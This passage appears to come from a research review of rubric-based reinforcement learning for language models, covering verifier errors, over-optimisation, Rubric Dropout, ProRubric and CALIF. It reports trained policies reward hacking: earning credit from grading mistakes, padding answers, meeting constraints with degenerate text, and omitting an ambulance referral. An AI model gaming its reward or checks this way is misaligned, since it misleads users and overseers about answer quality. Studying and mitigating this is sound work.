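Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a policy's gains come from the verifier's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. The table shows the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three rejected.

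| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. The share of errors is much higher among new credits, partly because doubtful cases are the most likely to change from one checkpoint to the next. That is a weaker explanation for why the share rose during training, and the rise suggests that the policy was increasingly earning reward from grading errors. The same rise occurred with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

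The verifier's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted a response that met only part of a compound criterion, inferred a claim that was not in the response, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise point. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end. However, a better verifier can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, but judges who didn't see it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

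A panel of frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write responses given the rubric, then measured how much less probable the same text was under the policy without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric. It tracked the panel's scores in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the point where real improvement stopped, although the training reward was still rising.

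### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the full pattern of over-optimisation with rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. On difficult HealthBench questions, the gold judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score kept rising, to 72%.

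When a rubric never changes, the policy may be able to satisfy a criterion like "well organised" on thousands of prompts with one easy trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy list. The proposed remedy removes a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

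| Questions and reward | Highest gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mainly after the gold score peaked. A developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from dropout, but finding the peak requires the expensive judge. Even with dropout, the gold score on science questions fell 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric.

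A simple example suggests why dropout would slow an exploit without stopping it. Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being absent, both leads average 3 points. The first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of 1.2. Dropout therefore makes exploiting one criterion a less reliable source of reward than broad improvement, but before GRPO's division it halves the average lead from both. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

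Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and if one is dropped, the other still rewards the same trick. With 50% dropout, two duplicates disappear together a quarter of the time if the method drops them independently, but half the time if it drops them as a block. Dropping similar criteria together improved the gold score further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was exploiting.

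### How easy points replace the important one

A rubric can also reward a bad answer even when the verifier judges every criterion correctly. Suppose somebody describes symptoms of a heart attack. The rubric gives 3 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 1 point each for explaining the urgency, warning them not to drive, and four pieces of general health advice. Answer A covers the ambulance, the urgency and the warning, so it scores 5. Answer B covers everything except the ambulance and scores 6.

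| How the points combine | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| The three emergency criteria count only together | 5/9 | 4/9 |

Under the weighted sum, the response that leaves out the ambulance ranks higher because its general advice earns more points than the omission loses. Grouping the emergency criteria reverses the ranking, even though their wording stays the same.

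*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this idea on medical questions with Qwen3-4B, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge the answers on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria specific to each example, the kind of score that training tries to raise. Appropriateness is scored under physicians' criteria held out from training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

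| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop.

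ProRubric, the proposed method, groups the criteria into two to five phases of care. An answer earns points for a phase only if it meets all of that phase's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent treatment. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points, but the trained policy's answers remained much less appropriate than the untrained policy's. Points still add up across phases, so extra material can raise the score.

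Strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement. Partial credit for each phase did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, at 36.3, and so did one overall score for the whole list. Under all three rewards, no criterion earns points on its own. This qualifies the RIFL result, where the alternative to all-or-nothing credit was separate credit for each criterion.

The damage also depends on the task. In a comparison of four domains, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A response can meet many of the medical criteria merely by mentioning something. When the researchers edited the untrained model's medical answers, naming an extra item raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

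### Training with programmed checks

A program that counts words correctly will reject a response of the wrong length even if the response claims to have the right number of words. Pyatkin and colleagues used such programs to compute the reward in training. They added up to six constraints to each prompt, drawn from IFEval and 29 new types, and kept a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. They then trained with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and rewarding each response for the constraints it met.

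Training raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. None of IFBench's constraint types appeared in training, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy the types it trained on. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though the test prompts contain at most three.

But the model's score for general helpfulness on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Many models write a decent recipe but break the rule, while models trained on programmed checks tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe.

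They suggested adding a preference reward model's score to balance the two aims. The checklist study found the opposite weakness in policies trained with such models, so the two kinds of reward may complement each other.

Checks by a language model can also fill part of the gap. *VerIF* (2025) uses programs to check constraints such as length and a language model to check constraints such as style. The combination scored 84.5 on IFEval and 72.0 on CFBench, another test of constraints. Without the language model, it scored 74.7 and 59.0. Two versions without the programs scored 76.2 and 81.7 on IFEval, but 73.0 and 70.0 on CFBench, so the programs helped mainly on IFEval, which also uses programs to check responses.

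Rubrics without exact checks may not help models follow exact instructions. Weng and colleagues compared the open model Rubicon-Preview, trained with rubric rewards, with the Qwen model it started from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended tasks, especially Arena-Hard, but worse on IFEval and IFBench.

### Meeting the constraint and answering the question

Yoon and colleagues measured the conflict between constraints and quality directly. They trained three models, two of them with and without written reasoning, making five set-ups. IFBench's programs checked the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

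| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Programmed checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint makes the question hard to answer. But quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, when a policy had already met the constraints before training. The policy had evidently learned to write worse answers even where doing so could not improve constraint satisfaction.

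CALIF, the remedy, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x).

The first factor on the right depends on whether the response meets the constraints, which is what the programs check. The second is how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone, which the programs don't measure. DeepSeek's reply of "No. 0 1 2 3 4," meets the constraints but is an unlikely answer to almost any question.

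CALIF estimates the second factor with the starting policy. It hides the constraints and averages the logarithm of the probability that this policy gives each token of the response. Two reference responses, both written by the starting policy before training, set the limits for each prompt. The lower limit is the average for its response to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the average for its response without the constraints. The reward then depends on where a new response falls:

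- **Below the lower limit:** the ordinary reward from the programs.
- **Between the limits:** the same reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided that the response meets at least one constraint.
- **Above the upper limit:** zero.

The upper limit is needed because highly predictable text isn't always good. A policy can raise the average probability of its text by repeating a phrase, since each repetition becomes easier to predict. The researchers tested each part of the method on their smallest model.

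| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 22.22 | 3.98 |
| Programmed checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 |
| Checks plus a bonus that grows with probability | 36.78 | 1.91 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 |
| Checks with a much stronger KL penalty | 23.00 | 3.98 |

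When the bonus simply grew with probability, responses more than tripled in length and became repetitive. A strong KL penalty preserved quality, but only by preventing almost all the improvement in following constraints.

A bonus of 0.1 can matter even beside a reward of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses all meet the constraints and only one gets the bonus, that response's advantage is 1.73 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.01. This probably helps explain why CALIF preserved quality with bonuses anywhere from 0.001 to 1. Amplifying small differences causes trouble when they are noise, but it is useful here because the difference carries information.

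CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, and quality stayed close to its starting level. This follows from using the starting policy's own responses as the standard. A response that is better than anything the starting policy would write may get no bonus if that policy assigns it a low probability.

CALIF's benefits extended beyond constraints that a program can check. Across AdvancedIF and two other rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting policy in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on programmed checks alone did so in 14. The Tülu model's pass rate on AdvancedIF's single prompts rose from 27.7% to 32.9% with CALIF and to 28.4% with the checks alone.

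Yoon and colleagues also tried a version of the combined reward that Pyatkin and colleagues had suggested, with a language model judging quality. A response earned the bonus if it met at least one constraint and the judge scored it above average. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the Tülu policy reached a quality of 5.43 and a constraint score of 26.89, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 for CALIF. The judge used the same instructions as the final quality test, which gave this method an advantage on quality. CALIF needed no extra model. It did better on most of the rubric-based measures for the Tülu policy, but the results for a Qwen policy were more evenly split.
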